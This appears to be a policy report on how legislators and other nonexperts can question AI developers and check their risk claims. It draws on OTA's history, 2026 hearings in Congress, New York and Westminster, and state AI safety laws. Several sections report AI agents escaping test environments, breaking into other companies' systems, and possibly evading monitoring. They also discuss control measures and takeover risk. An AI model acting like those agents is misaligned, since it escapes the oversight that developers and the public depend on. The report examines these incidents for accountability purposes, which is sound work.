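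The Defense Department also objected on grounds of secrecy. Congress received the classified version, about 900 pages long, in August 1987. The department then spent months deciding what the public could read, and never cleared the last three chapters, which dealt with ways to defeat the system. OTA published only their tables of contents and main conclusions. Outside experts could therefore check the argument about software, but not the full analysis of Soviet countermeasures.

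### What Congress did with the findings

The news coverage dropped some of OTA's caution. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* said the system "likely would" fail catastrophically, but OTA had said only that the probability of catastrophic failure was large enough to take seriously. A member of Congress who relied on the newspaper would have been more certain of such a failure than the analysts were.

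According to The New Atlantis, the report gave Democrats in Congress arguments for scaling back the programme. Shuger, in *How to revolutionize Washington with 140 people*, suggests that OTA may already have stopped it. That probably gives OTA too much credit, because Congress was already holding back money. According to the report, the programme's planned experiments would cost substantially more than Congress had been providing.

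Doubts also came from outside OTA. The Scientist's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* describes a report by physicists that found too little progress to judge whether beam weapons could ever work in a missile defense system. The physicist Jeremiah Sullivan sat on both that panel and OTA's, so the two reports were not fully independent.

It is hard to say whether this made members better judges of the government's answers. OTA did give them specific objections, not just general scepticism. But Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* recounts that Democrats used the findings against a Republican president's programme, while many Republicans thought OTA was biased. Members who accepted or rejected the analysis along party lines would have gained better arguments without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones. Nobody built the system, so events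 did not settle who was right about the software.

### Why OTA closed and what replaced it

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut the legislature's own spending. OTA accounted for less than 1% of the legislative branch's budget, so closing it in 1995 saved little. Graves and Schuman think the main motive was symbolic, since a Congress that had closed one of its own agencies could more easily demand cuts elsewhere. They cite a Heritage Foundation witness who told a hearing that OTA did "good work and useful work" but recommended abolishing it. The New Atlantis gives more weight to lasting Republican anger about missile defence. The explanations are compatible, because the party needed something to cut and felt little loyalty to OTA.

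OTA also had little support among ordinary members. It worked mainly for committee chairs, and many of the newly elected members hardly knew it existed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, started a small technology assessment programme in 2002. *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (Graves, 2018) reports that the programme produced several studies a year with far less money than the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had. By January 2020 the GAO had a new science and technology team of 70 and planned to double it, to about OTA's former size.

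Members of Congress tried to restore OTA's funding in 2016, 2017 and 2018, but failed in votes that mostly followed party lines. Graves and Schuman proposed a compromise in which the GAO would concentrate on federal programmes and spending, and a smaller new office would do faster work on emerging technologies.

### Whether legislators catch more bad answers

The best evidence for these offices comes from individual cases. In 1983 a committee asked OTA about lie detectors. OTA found no scientific support for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress strictly limited their use by employers. In 1994 OTA examined a plan by the Social Security Administration to spend more than $1 billion on computers, and found that the agency had not thought enough about how it would use them. Congress worked from OTA's options and saved several hundred million dollars, though OTA does not deserve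 all the credit, because another congressional agency had already noticed problems with the plan. Both studies found weak support for a claim or plan, and an overseer of an AI developer needs to be able to do much the same.

The German office has examples too. In 2003, after its study of nanotechnology, the Bundestag called for research into whether nanomaterials might harm health.

Legislative staff generally say they value this help. In surveys, most congressional staff called OTA's reports useful. Bennett counts 54 debates, committee reports and library briefings that cited the British office's work between January and July 2025. But members can cite a briefing simply because it supports what they already think, and Bütschi and Almeida (2016) warn in *Technology Assessment for Parliaments* that politicians may pick the findings that suit them.

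None of this evidence shows that legislators with such an office catch more bad answers than legislators without one. The case histories are mostly selected successes, the surveys measure satisfaction, and the citations measure use. None of them counts the good answers that members wrongly doubted after reading a report. Bennett describes a 2023 review by Ouimet and colleagues of research on how legislatures use evidence. The review lists fact-checking and scoring political points among the uses, but it does not measure whether members became more accurate.

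Evidence from other nonexperts is mixed. Discussion helped student jurors only after a lawyer had pointed out a study's flaws, and a good analyst could do the same for a committee. But a list of suggested questions did not help Recchia's freelancers. Giving a senator questions before a hearing may therefore help little unless someone also explains what a bad answer would sound like.

Researchers could use the German selection process to test whether technical staff make legislators better questioners. Members propose 40 to 50 subjects in each round, and the office can study about 12. If the committee drew lots among the subjects that nearly made the list, researchers could compare later hearings on the subjects drawn with hearings on the rest. Specialists who did not know which subjects had been drawn could mark the inadequate answers in the transcripts and check whether members had challenged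 them more often than the sound ones. Collecting enough hearings would take years, but the office would have little extra work.

### Four objections

The most common complaint about OTA was that it was slow. An average study took 18 months, and an AI developer would probably have replaced a model before a study of it came out. Former staff reply that OTA handled slow-building problems, the "termites in the basement", and left urgent ones to others. Carter's paper supports them, because its arguments relied on general features of missiles and beam weapons and stayed relevant as particular designs changed. A slow office could similarly explain why an exam on network security is poor evidence about a model's ability to guide an attacker, and that explanation would apply to the next model too. The British and German offices have added shorter formats for urgent questions.

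Caution about drawing conclusions is harder to defend. OTA offered options, and one leading congressman complained that he needed "clear strategic advice" instead. The British office is even more cautious and gives no conclusions or recommendations of its own. This is sensible if the question is what the law should be. But if a developer's claim is unsupported, a briefing that only presents it alongside a critic's view could leave members thinking that the experts simply disagree. An office can present both sides and still say which it finds more convincing, as OTA did in its software finding.

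Reviewers can also make an office more cautious. The British office sends its drafts to every contributor it mentions by name or institution, so a developer that helped with a briefing would see the text before Parliament did. Reviewers may comment only on accuracy, impartiality and focus, but a company could still press hard for changes to the wording of a damaging sentence, and the office would need enough expertise to resist.

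An office also depends on the politicians it advises. In March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out, Senator Ted Stevens warned that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking on such partisan subjects. Denmark's parliament lost its office after the 2011 election, though the organisation survived as a foundation. These cases give a director a reason not to tell a committee that a powerful company's answer is wrong. The German office has some protection, because the parties agree on its subjects in advance and an outside institute employs the analysts. It has survived several changes of government, but the Bundestag still pays for it, and nobody knows whether it could survive a fight as bitter as the one over missile defence.

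The last objection matters most for AI. These offices mainly rely on people who agree to talk to them. OTA's board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, according to the text of the act published by the Government Publishing Office, but apparently never did. OTA's supporters can say it didn't need to, since its reputation persuaded even busy executives to cooperate.

That reply is weaker when the evidence could damage the company that holds it. In the missile defence case, the executive branch held the secrets and gave Carter clearance to read them. A congressional analyst has no such arrangement with an AI developer. Without the company's logs, an analyst can notice that a test doesn't support a claim but can't discover a test the company left out. A committee with subpoena power could demand the records and have its analysts read them. Britain's AI Security Institute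 can test some models itself, but it belongs to the government, so a parliament that relies on it again depends on the executive for its facts.

### What the offices have done on AI

The British office has published briefings on AI, and three members cited its research in a July 2025 debate on generative AI in schools. It has also helped to bring a university researcher specialising in AI into Parliament for three days a week. Someone in that post could develop the kind of meta-expertise that Buckmaster and Thomas want parliamentary staff to have. The German office has studied what ChatGPT means for education and has reported on autonomous weapons, according to Grunwald.

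These subjects mostly concern how a country should use and regulate AI, not how to check what a developer has told a committee about its own model. Bennett does not mention any briefing to prepare members for a hearing with an AI developer. One may have taken place without outsiders knowing, because committee staff use the office's confidential question service to plan inquiries and find witnesses.

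The service normally answers questions only about the office's recent publications, so it could not help the committee much with a model that came out last month. It would refer the committee to the parliamentary library or, if the library was too busy, perhaps to an outside expert. The office helped members and parliamentary staff reach outside expertise more than 200 times in the first half of 2025. For a hearing with an AI developer, the office should tell the committee whether the expert has worked for that developer or depends on it for access to its models.

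## How AI companies have answered lawmakers' questions

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of their test environment during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own agents, reportedly at three companies. Much of lawmakers' questioning that year was about these incidents, which were an unusual subject because they had already happened and the companies should have had records of them.

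### The August letters

On 10 August, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic. Led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, 29 members signed the letter to OpenAI, and 22 signed the letter to Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI had until 24 August to answer 23 questions.

In both letters, the members asked exactly how the agents had escaped. They also asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents during testing and whether any had evaded the controls meant to contain them. They asked Anthropic what protocols it had introduced since its own break-ins.

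Nobody needs technical training to ask these questions, and a company that kept proper logs could answer them from its records. But a company could truthfully say it had found no evasion even if it left some tests unmonitored. Reuters had reported that monitoring systems were off during some earlier OpenAI tests. If so, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had seen no agent evade its monitoring in those tests. A better question would be how many tests ran without monitoring, who decided that, and how the company knows what happened in them. A legislator would be unlikely to think of asking this without the Reuters report.

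It is unclear what either company sent back, or which of the 23 questions OpenAI left unanswered. The signers had little power to compel answers because Democrats were the minority in the House and could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena themselves. The letters urged Congress to hold hearings. A company that ignored such a letter risked bad publicity but probably no legal penalty.

Lawmakers could make it more embarrassing for a company to leave questions unanswered by publishing each question with the company's reply beside it. A long, courteous letter that answers only 15 of 23 questions can still look complete, but the eight gaps would be much harder to miss in a table. A clerk with no knowledge of AI could fill in most of the table.

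### The New York hearing

Eight weeks later, the New York City Council questioned four AI companies while it considered ten bills on AI. It was the first hearing before all 51 members since 2022 (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). That morning, Chen reported that AI agents had also broken into the systems of several federal agencies. The federal government was doing little to press the companies. President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" and had just signed an agreement on voluntary steps that, in Izaguirre's words, largely "allows them to self-police".

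Three former researchers gave the Council specific claims as well as warnings. Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said of the July incident, "It took days for OpenAI to find out." Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said he had tried to stop a deal between Google and the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed the deal while its senior policy staff were still reviewing those pages.

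Some of these witnesses were in a better position to know than others. Turner described something he had done himself, and Coxon had left Anthropic only the month before. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so he must have learned about the delay from someone else. He may well be right, but the Council had good reason to check his claim before relying on it.

All three claims were specific enough to ask the companies about. A councillor could ask what share of new code a person reads before the company uses it, or when the agents got out and when OpenAI noticed. Google sent Alice Friend, a global director of AI policy, who was well placed to find out whether the company had signed the Pentagon deal in the middle of a review, since answering that doesn't take an engineer.

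A nonexpert can also easily interpret the delay in noticing misbehaviour. An agent that takes one step every ten seconds could take almost 26,000 steps in three days. If a company says it can shut down a misbehaving agent, the Council can reasonably ask how long the company would take to notice.

SpaceXAI avoided all such questions by staying away despite a subpoena, and Speaker Julie Menin planned to go to court over it. The Council also subpoenaed two critics, Kokotajlo and Turner, and both testified. SpaceXAI may eventually have to appear, but it avoided the public scolding that the companies at the hearing received. If the court is slow, the next company to be subpoenaed may also stay away.

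### Six exchanges, sorted

The accounts of the hearing contain enough detail to classify six exchanges. Two are the replies by OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer about the worst-case risk. In a third, Menin asked Shane Cahill of Meta the same question, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. Two more come from 710 WOR's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026), a short summary that the radio station produced with AI assistance, so they are less certain and lack the speakers' exact words. The sixth is Turner's estimate, which is included because critics can give inadequate answers too.

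| Subject | Reported answer | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The size of the worst-case risk | Dwyer did not know and thought the number did not matter. | Adequate if OpenAI has no estimate; incomplete if it has one |
| The same, after Menin's rebuke | Dwyer said that what matters is the commitment to safety. | Responsive to a different question |
| The size of the worst-case risk | Cahill did not have a precise quantifiable framework in front of him. | Probably true but incomplete |
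| Whether AI systems will always keep to their safeguards | The companies could not guarantee it. | Adequate |
| Whether the companies will accept legal responsibility for harm | They could not guarantee that either. | Evasive, unless the witnesses lacked authority to answer |
| The chance of an AI takeover | Turner put it at "roughly one in three". | More confident than the evidence, if he meant it as a measurement |

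Menin called Cahill's answer "troubling at best", but it would have been more useful to ask whether Meta had such a framework anywhere, since Cahill had spoken only about what was in front of him. Meta could have sent the Council an existing framework the next day, but if there was none, his answer gave the wrong impression.

The refusal to guarantee that safeguards will always hold was probably less worrying than it sounded. Nobody can honestly promise that a safeguard will never fail, so a guarantee would have been more worrying. The Council would have learned more by asking how often the safeguards had failed in the past year.

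Uncertainty about how AI behaves does not excuse a witness from saying whether the company would accept legal responsibility for harm, because that is the company's decision. The witness may have other reasons not to answer. A policy director usually cannot bind the company, and its lawyers would not want anyone to accept liability before knowing what the harm was. In that case the witness should say who can answer, and when.

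Some reporters thought the companies had also changed the subject by talking about the benefits of AI. *A Few of the Diseases Invoked by AI Execs* (Edwards, 2026) accused them of naming diseases to evade the Council's safety questions. Dwyer, for example, told the Council that AI could help scientists develop cancer treatments. But a council considering ten bills needs to know what benefits they might prevent, and some people in the industry plainly care about those benefits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family. Lawmakers can check for evasion by crossing out everything about benefits and seeing whether any answer to the question is left.

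New York City Public Advocate Jumaane Williams made dodging harder by asking the companies which guardrail they would resist most. He said the question implied that lawmakers should then pursue that guardrail. That implication weakens an otherwise good question, because it gives companies a strong reason to name a rule they could accept. A company might also resist a rule because the rule is bad. It would have been better to ask for a yes or no on each of the ten bills. Anthropic's Logan Graham told the Council that his company welcomes "smart regulation", which doesn't commit it to supporting any of the bills unless someone specifies which ones qualify.

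No one has shown any statement in the six exchanges to be false. That is mildly reassuring, but it is also what one would expect if nonexperts can notice when a company changes the subject but can't check its factual claims. The Council had no logs to compare with the companies' answers, and the details that made those answers look incomplete came from journalists and former employees.

### The missing risk figure

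Stan reports that staff from all four companies failed to put a number on the worst case. Their answers therefore could not help Menin tell a candid company from an evasive one, and scolding all four shows only general scepticism.

The wording of the question made a useful answer less likely. "The risk posed by AI" could refer to one company's models or everyone's, over the next year or the next century. Quantifying a worst-case scenario could mean estimating how likely it is or how many people it would kill.

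Dwyer's argument that 1%, 10% and 20% are all unacceptable is sound when the decision is whether to train a particular model. If no one should accept a risk above one in a thousand, all three figures lead to the same decision. But the Council had to decide which bills were worth passing, and that depends heavily on the size of the risk. If a bill requiring third-party approval cut the risk by a quarter, it would remove five percentage points from a 20% risk but only a quarter of a point from a 1% risk. The first benefit is 20 times as large and would justify much more expense and delay.

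Menin could also have asked Dwyer whether the risk from OpenAI's own models is below 1%. Dwyer had said that a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, and OpenAI is still training models, so it presumably thinks its own models carry less risk than that. If Dwyer had said yes, Menin could have asked for the evidence. A no would have contradicted the standard Dwyer had just stated, and another "I don't know" would have meant that OpenAI could not tell whether it was meeting that standard. Dwyer might fairly have replied that most of the danger comes from other developers, but even that would have been more useful to the Council than a statement about commitment.

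The companies have a better argument against giving a single figure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the risk depends on choices, such as how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He published this in November, so it was not a reply to Menin, but a company witness could have made much the same argument.

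Amodei is right that the risk isn't fixed, but a risk that depends on choices can still be estimated for each choice. A surgeon can tell a patient how much safer an operation would be if the patient quit smoking first. Coxon's forecast of losing control of AI was already of this kind, because he limited it to "the current path". If developers' choices largely determine the danger, developers should have some idea how much each choice changes it. A company can therefore reasonably decline to give one number, but its refusal to compare the options is harder to justify.

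A witness may decline to give a figure for the risk of an AI takeover because they don't know it, since there are no past cases to count. They may also have an estimate but keep it private for fear that it will become a headline or evidence in a lawsuit. An overseer can't tell which reason applies, but can ask directly whether anyone at the company has written down an estimate.

Turner has no past takeovers to count either, so giving a number, "roughly one in three," doesn't make his answer better grounded. Coxon put the chance of losing control above one half. The two men may have been estimating different things, because Turner was talking about a takeover and Coxon about what happens if nothing changes. If they were estimating the same thing, at least one of them was wrong. The accounts of the hearing give no calculation behind either estimate.

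Track records would take too long to show which estimate is better. Suppose Turner's figure covers the next ten years, with the risk spread evenly, and a rival puts the chance at 1%. The chance of five years passing without a takeover is 82% under Turner's estimate and 99.5% under the rival's. If that happened, someone who initially found the two equally credible should put only 55% on the rival's being right. The Council will have voted on its bills long before then.

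The alarm of three former insiders is also weak evidence of what the typical researcher believes, because the Council invited people who had already gone public with warnings. Each large developer probably has a few employees who are that worried, whether its typical researcher puts the risk at 30% or 3%. The Council could learn more about the typical view from an anonymous survey of current safety staff, if the companies allowed one.

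The estimates still have some value because they show that people who knew the technology well enough to work on it consider a disaster quite possible, and a councillor should want to know why. But the Council could also have asked for checkable figures, such as how many times a company's agents had left a test environment that year and the longest it took anyone to notice. Menin could not have worked out the chance of a catastrophe from these figures, but a company could hardly call them unknowable. If it did not have them, that would be an important finding.

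### What changes when a company sends policy staff

Three of the four company witnesses in New York worked on policy. Eight days later, four company witnesses were due before a House of Commons committee. Three had "policy" in their job titles, and the fourth, Owen Larter, was a senior director at Google DeepMind.

Companies have good reasons to send policy directors rather than engineers to answer lawmakers' questions. Lawmakers are usually deciding on rules, and a policy director knows which rules the company supports and what it can promise. An engineer may know only one part of the system, and could reveal a security weakness by answering too freely in public.

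"I don't know" is weaker evidence that a company has no answer when it comes from someone who would not be expected to know. Suppose a councillor thinks it equally likely that a company has the answer to a technical question and that it doesn't. If the company has the answer, there is a 30% chance that its policy director knows it and an 80% chance that the engineer who ran the tests does. After an honest "I don't know", the councillor should be 59% confident that the company has no answer if the policy director said it, and 83% confident if the engineer did.

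Graham's failure to give a figure is more informative than Cahill's because Graham runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. If Anthropic had a well-founded estimate of the worst case, he would probably know it. This is some evidence that the companies were being honest about the uncertainty, but it is not strong, since a technical manager could have been told to keep quiet as easily as anyone else.

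Sending a technical witness does not guarantee technical answers either; somebody has to ask for them. The remarks that Izaguirre quotes from Graham, including one about working relentlessly "to do the science of mitigating the risks", are as general as the others. A good question for Graham, and one he could not have referred to a colleague, would have been whether his team's tests had given any warning before July that Anthropic's agents might break into other companies.

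An overseer can also send the technical questions in advance and ask for a witness who worked on the tests. If the company sends a policy director anyway, the overseer can ask who at the company would know the answer and by what date that person will reply in writing. Cahill's answer about the missing framework needed this follow-up.

### Westminster and independent verification

The British hearing, on 13 October, had three panels of witnesses, each due to start an hour after the last. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists them:

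1. At 2pm, Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards, and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, who had helped to propose the debate method for supervising AI in 2018.
2. At 3pm, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords who heads its policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.
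3. At 4pm, Henry de Zoete, the director of the AI Security Institute, and two senior civil servants.

This order is sensible because the members could put the critics' most specific claims to the companies while the critics' evidence was fresh, then ask the officials which side's account matched what the government had seen. But an hour is very short for four company witnesses. Each had about 15 minutes, including questions, and if all 11 committee members wanted a turn, each member had between five and six minutes for the whole panel. Also, Kokotajlo had testified in New York the week before, so the similar warnings that the two bodies heard from former insiders came partly from the same person.

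The AI Security Institute was probably the most useful witness for checking the companies' answers. The British government founded it in 2023 to test advanced models and research their dangers, and its staff can do both. But it has no legal right to see a model, so it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. If its director tells the committee at a public hearing that a company's answer was wrong, the company may give the institute less access in the future.

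The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up this problem in its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that the institute "is not a regulator". It wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that any action will follow when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. If the institute found a model dangerous and its developer called it safe, the developer could still release it.

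The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, and the third is that nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims. At least four others also concern what overseers can find out. Britain has no legal power to get access to models, no requirement for safety evidence before release, no mandatory reporting of incidents and too little protection for whistleblowers. After members from three parties had questioned the companies, half of the gaps they listed were about getting better evidence. That seems the right lesson, though it does not show that they caught any particular bad answer on 13 October.

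Independent verification would have helped with some of the New York answers. A reviewer with access to OpenAI's logs could have determined when the agents escaped, when anyone noticed, and which tests ran with monitoring off. A reviewer could also have found out whether Meta had a framework for quantifying risk. But verification would not have made a witness answer the question about legal responsibility, and no reviewer could confirm that the chance of a takeover is one in three.

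Verification also wouldn't settle how much risk lawmakers should accept. The first of the ten gaps the committee identified is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds. The committee thinks the government should do both and be accountable to Parliament for its decisions. Menin had the same difficulty in New York. If Dwyer had answered "2%", the Council would have had no agreed limit to compare it with. Dwyer offered one by calling 1% unacceptable, but a company shouldn't choose the limit for its own products.

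It also matters who picks the verifiers. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests by the companies or by outside firms that the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, given the AI Security Institute's work, but the worry is serious because an outside firm that depends on developers for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The federation wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would weaken that dependence.

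The British committee has its own motive here, because it hopes the country will become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for others. A large assurance industry could give lawmakers many more qualified people to ask. But if developers are its main customers, its experts may have an interest in the answers they give Parliament, just as the developers' own experts do.

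## What a nonexpert can check in a written AI risk report

An overseer who gets a vague answer at a hearing may find a better one in writing. Several laws require the largest AI developers to report on the dangers of their models. A reader has more time than a questioner at a hearing, and can reread a passage, compare it with the last report, and look up what the company promised the year before.

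### What developers must disclose, and to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must do four things:

- Publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and comply with it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
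- Publish a report with each new model. It must summarise the risk assessments they made under the framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company, normally every three months.
- Tell the same office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

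A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A report can therefore comply without covering job losses or addictive chatbots.

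SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it can cover an answer that is true but incomplete. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which probably protects many overconfident statements. It also does little to stop a company from answering a different question from the one it was asked.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators amended the bill to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, add the good-faith exemption, and remove assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. They also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

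New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires nearly the same disclosures as SB 53. It also creates a developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

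The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Most of this information goes to the European Commission's AI Office, so a member of a national parliament may see less of it than the Commission's staff do.

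| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Risk assessments of new models | Published summaries | Published summaries | Published summaries that a computer can read | Documentation for the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
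| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit | The Commission can evaluate models |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The law firm Latham & Watkins reports the Illinois penalties. The European maximum would be about $600 million for the company with $20 billion in revenue.

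The incident reports have a large gap. California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's wording suggests why. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. An overseer who reads that a company reported no critical safety incidents should not conclude that its agents stayed within the systems they were allowed to use.

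Legislators may also learn little from the incidents that do count. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on them, but with anonymous, combined figures. It may share individual reports with the Legislature but doesn't have to. California's city councils have even less power, because SB 53 overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

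### Where "trust but verify" lacks verification

California calls its approach "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote for the governor. Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may expose people to serious dangers. The state therefore lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies check what the companies say, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws.

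SB 53 specifies what companies must disclose in much more detail than how anyone can verify it. A company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and how far they took part, but the law requires no minimum involvement. A company could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider had tested the model. The law also gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to run a model or read a company's logs. The office's best independent source may be employees who work on safety, because the law protects them if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger.

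Ziosi accepts that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure the government hears enough about serious incidents. The report also illustrates how hard it is to find experts without a stake. It discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. A legislator should know about these moves, though they don't make the report wrong.

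Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the California governor's working group as saying that "Transparency alone is insufficient", with the tobacco industry as its example. The advocacy group thinks that without a strong duty of outside verification, California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That is plausible, since the Attorney General will mostly see what the companies choose to write. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law well for the volume of disclosure but notes that it includes no check on whether readers understand the disclosures. For nonexpert overseers, that may be a more serious gap than weak verification.

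AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favorable, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both views can be right, because outsiders can hold a company to a published promise even if they can't yet check most of its claims.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further. Its engrossed text, the version one chamber passed, gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

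But the company still chooses the auditor. The audit also covers compliance with the law, which mostly means checking whether the company did what it promised in its framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. An auditor might confirm that the company ran its network security exam on schedule without establishing whether the results are evidence about the risk of cyberattacks.

Qualified auditors may also be scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing OpenAI's proposals for governing AI, says that audits and similar reports depend on evaluation methods and accredited assessors that don't exist yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. An overseer could easily take "independently audited" to mean "safe",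 and CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about such pitfalls.

### Eight questions for a risk report

Until verification improves, most overseers will have to work from the text. These eight questions would help them, and none requires technical training to ask:

1. What exactly does the company claim?
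2. What did it test?
3. Does the test support the claim?
4. Did the company fix its danger threshold before the test?
5. Who ran the test?
6. What result would have stopped the release?
7. What has changed since the last version?
8. What do rival reports state that this one omits?

The first three checks come from the policymakers' guide by Salaudeen and colleagues. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish things that a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. A test can directly support the claim "The model refused 98% of harmful requests in our test", but no single test can establish that "The model is under control", because control is an abstract quality. A reader can find most of the claims that need extra evidence by underlining the abstract words in a report's summary.

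They also list ways a test can fail to support a claim. Two are easy to turn into questions about safety: whether the test covers all the relevant cases, and whether its results would hold in other settings. They propose that developers of AI for critical uses such as healthcare state, before release, what claims their tests are meant to support and why the tests are good evidence for them. A legislature could ask for the same in risk reports, so that readers spend less time guessing what a test was for.

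The fourth question matters because a company that already has its results can set the danger threshold just above them. A dispute from February 2026 shows how hard this can be to judge. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report for the same model.

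OpenAI may have meant this all along, but a reader who sees the clarification and the result in the same document can't tell whether the rule came first. Overseers can reduce this problem by asking for the exact threshold before the next model is finished and keeping a dated copy of the answer.

The sixth question is whether the test results could have changed the decision to release the model. A company might write that it "carefully considered" its results before release, which would be true whatever the results were. It would tell readers more by writing that it would have held the model back if more than 1% of attacks had succeeded, because they can compare that threshold with the result.

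### The questions applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards, and SB 53 lets companies use one as their report on a new model. Three parts of this card show what a careful nonexpert can find.

The first is the rating for cyberattacks. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. The claim is clear and specific. It is also more credible because it goes partly against OpenAI's interest, though a company may not mind customers hearing how capable its model is.

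A claim that a model can do something also needs less evidence than a claim that it can't. If the model carries out one advanced attack without help in a realistic test, that largely settles the question, while a hundred failed attempts would still leave room for doubt.

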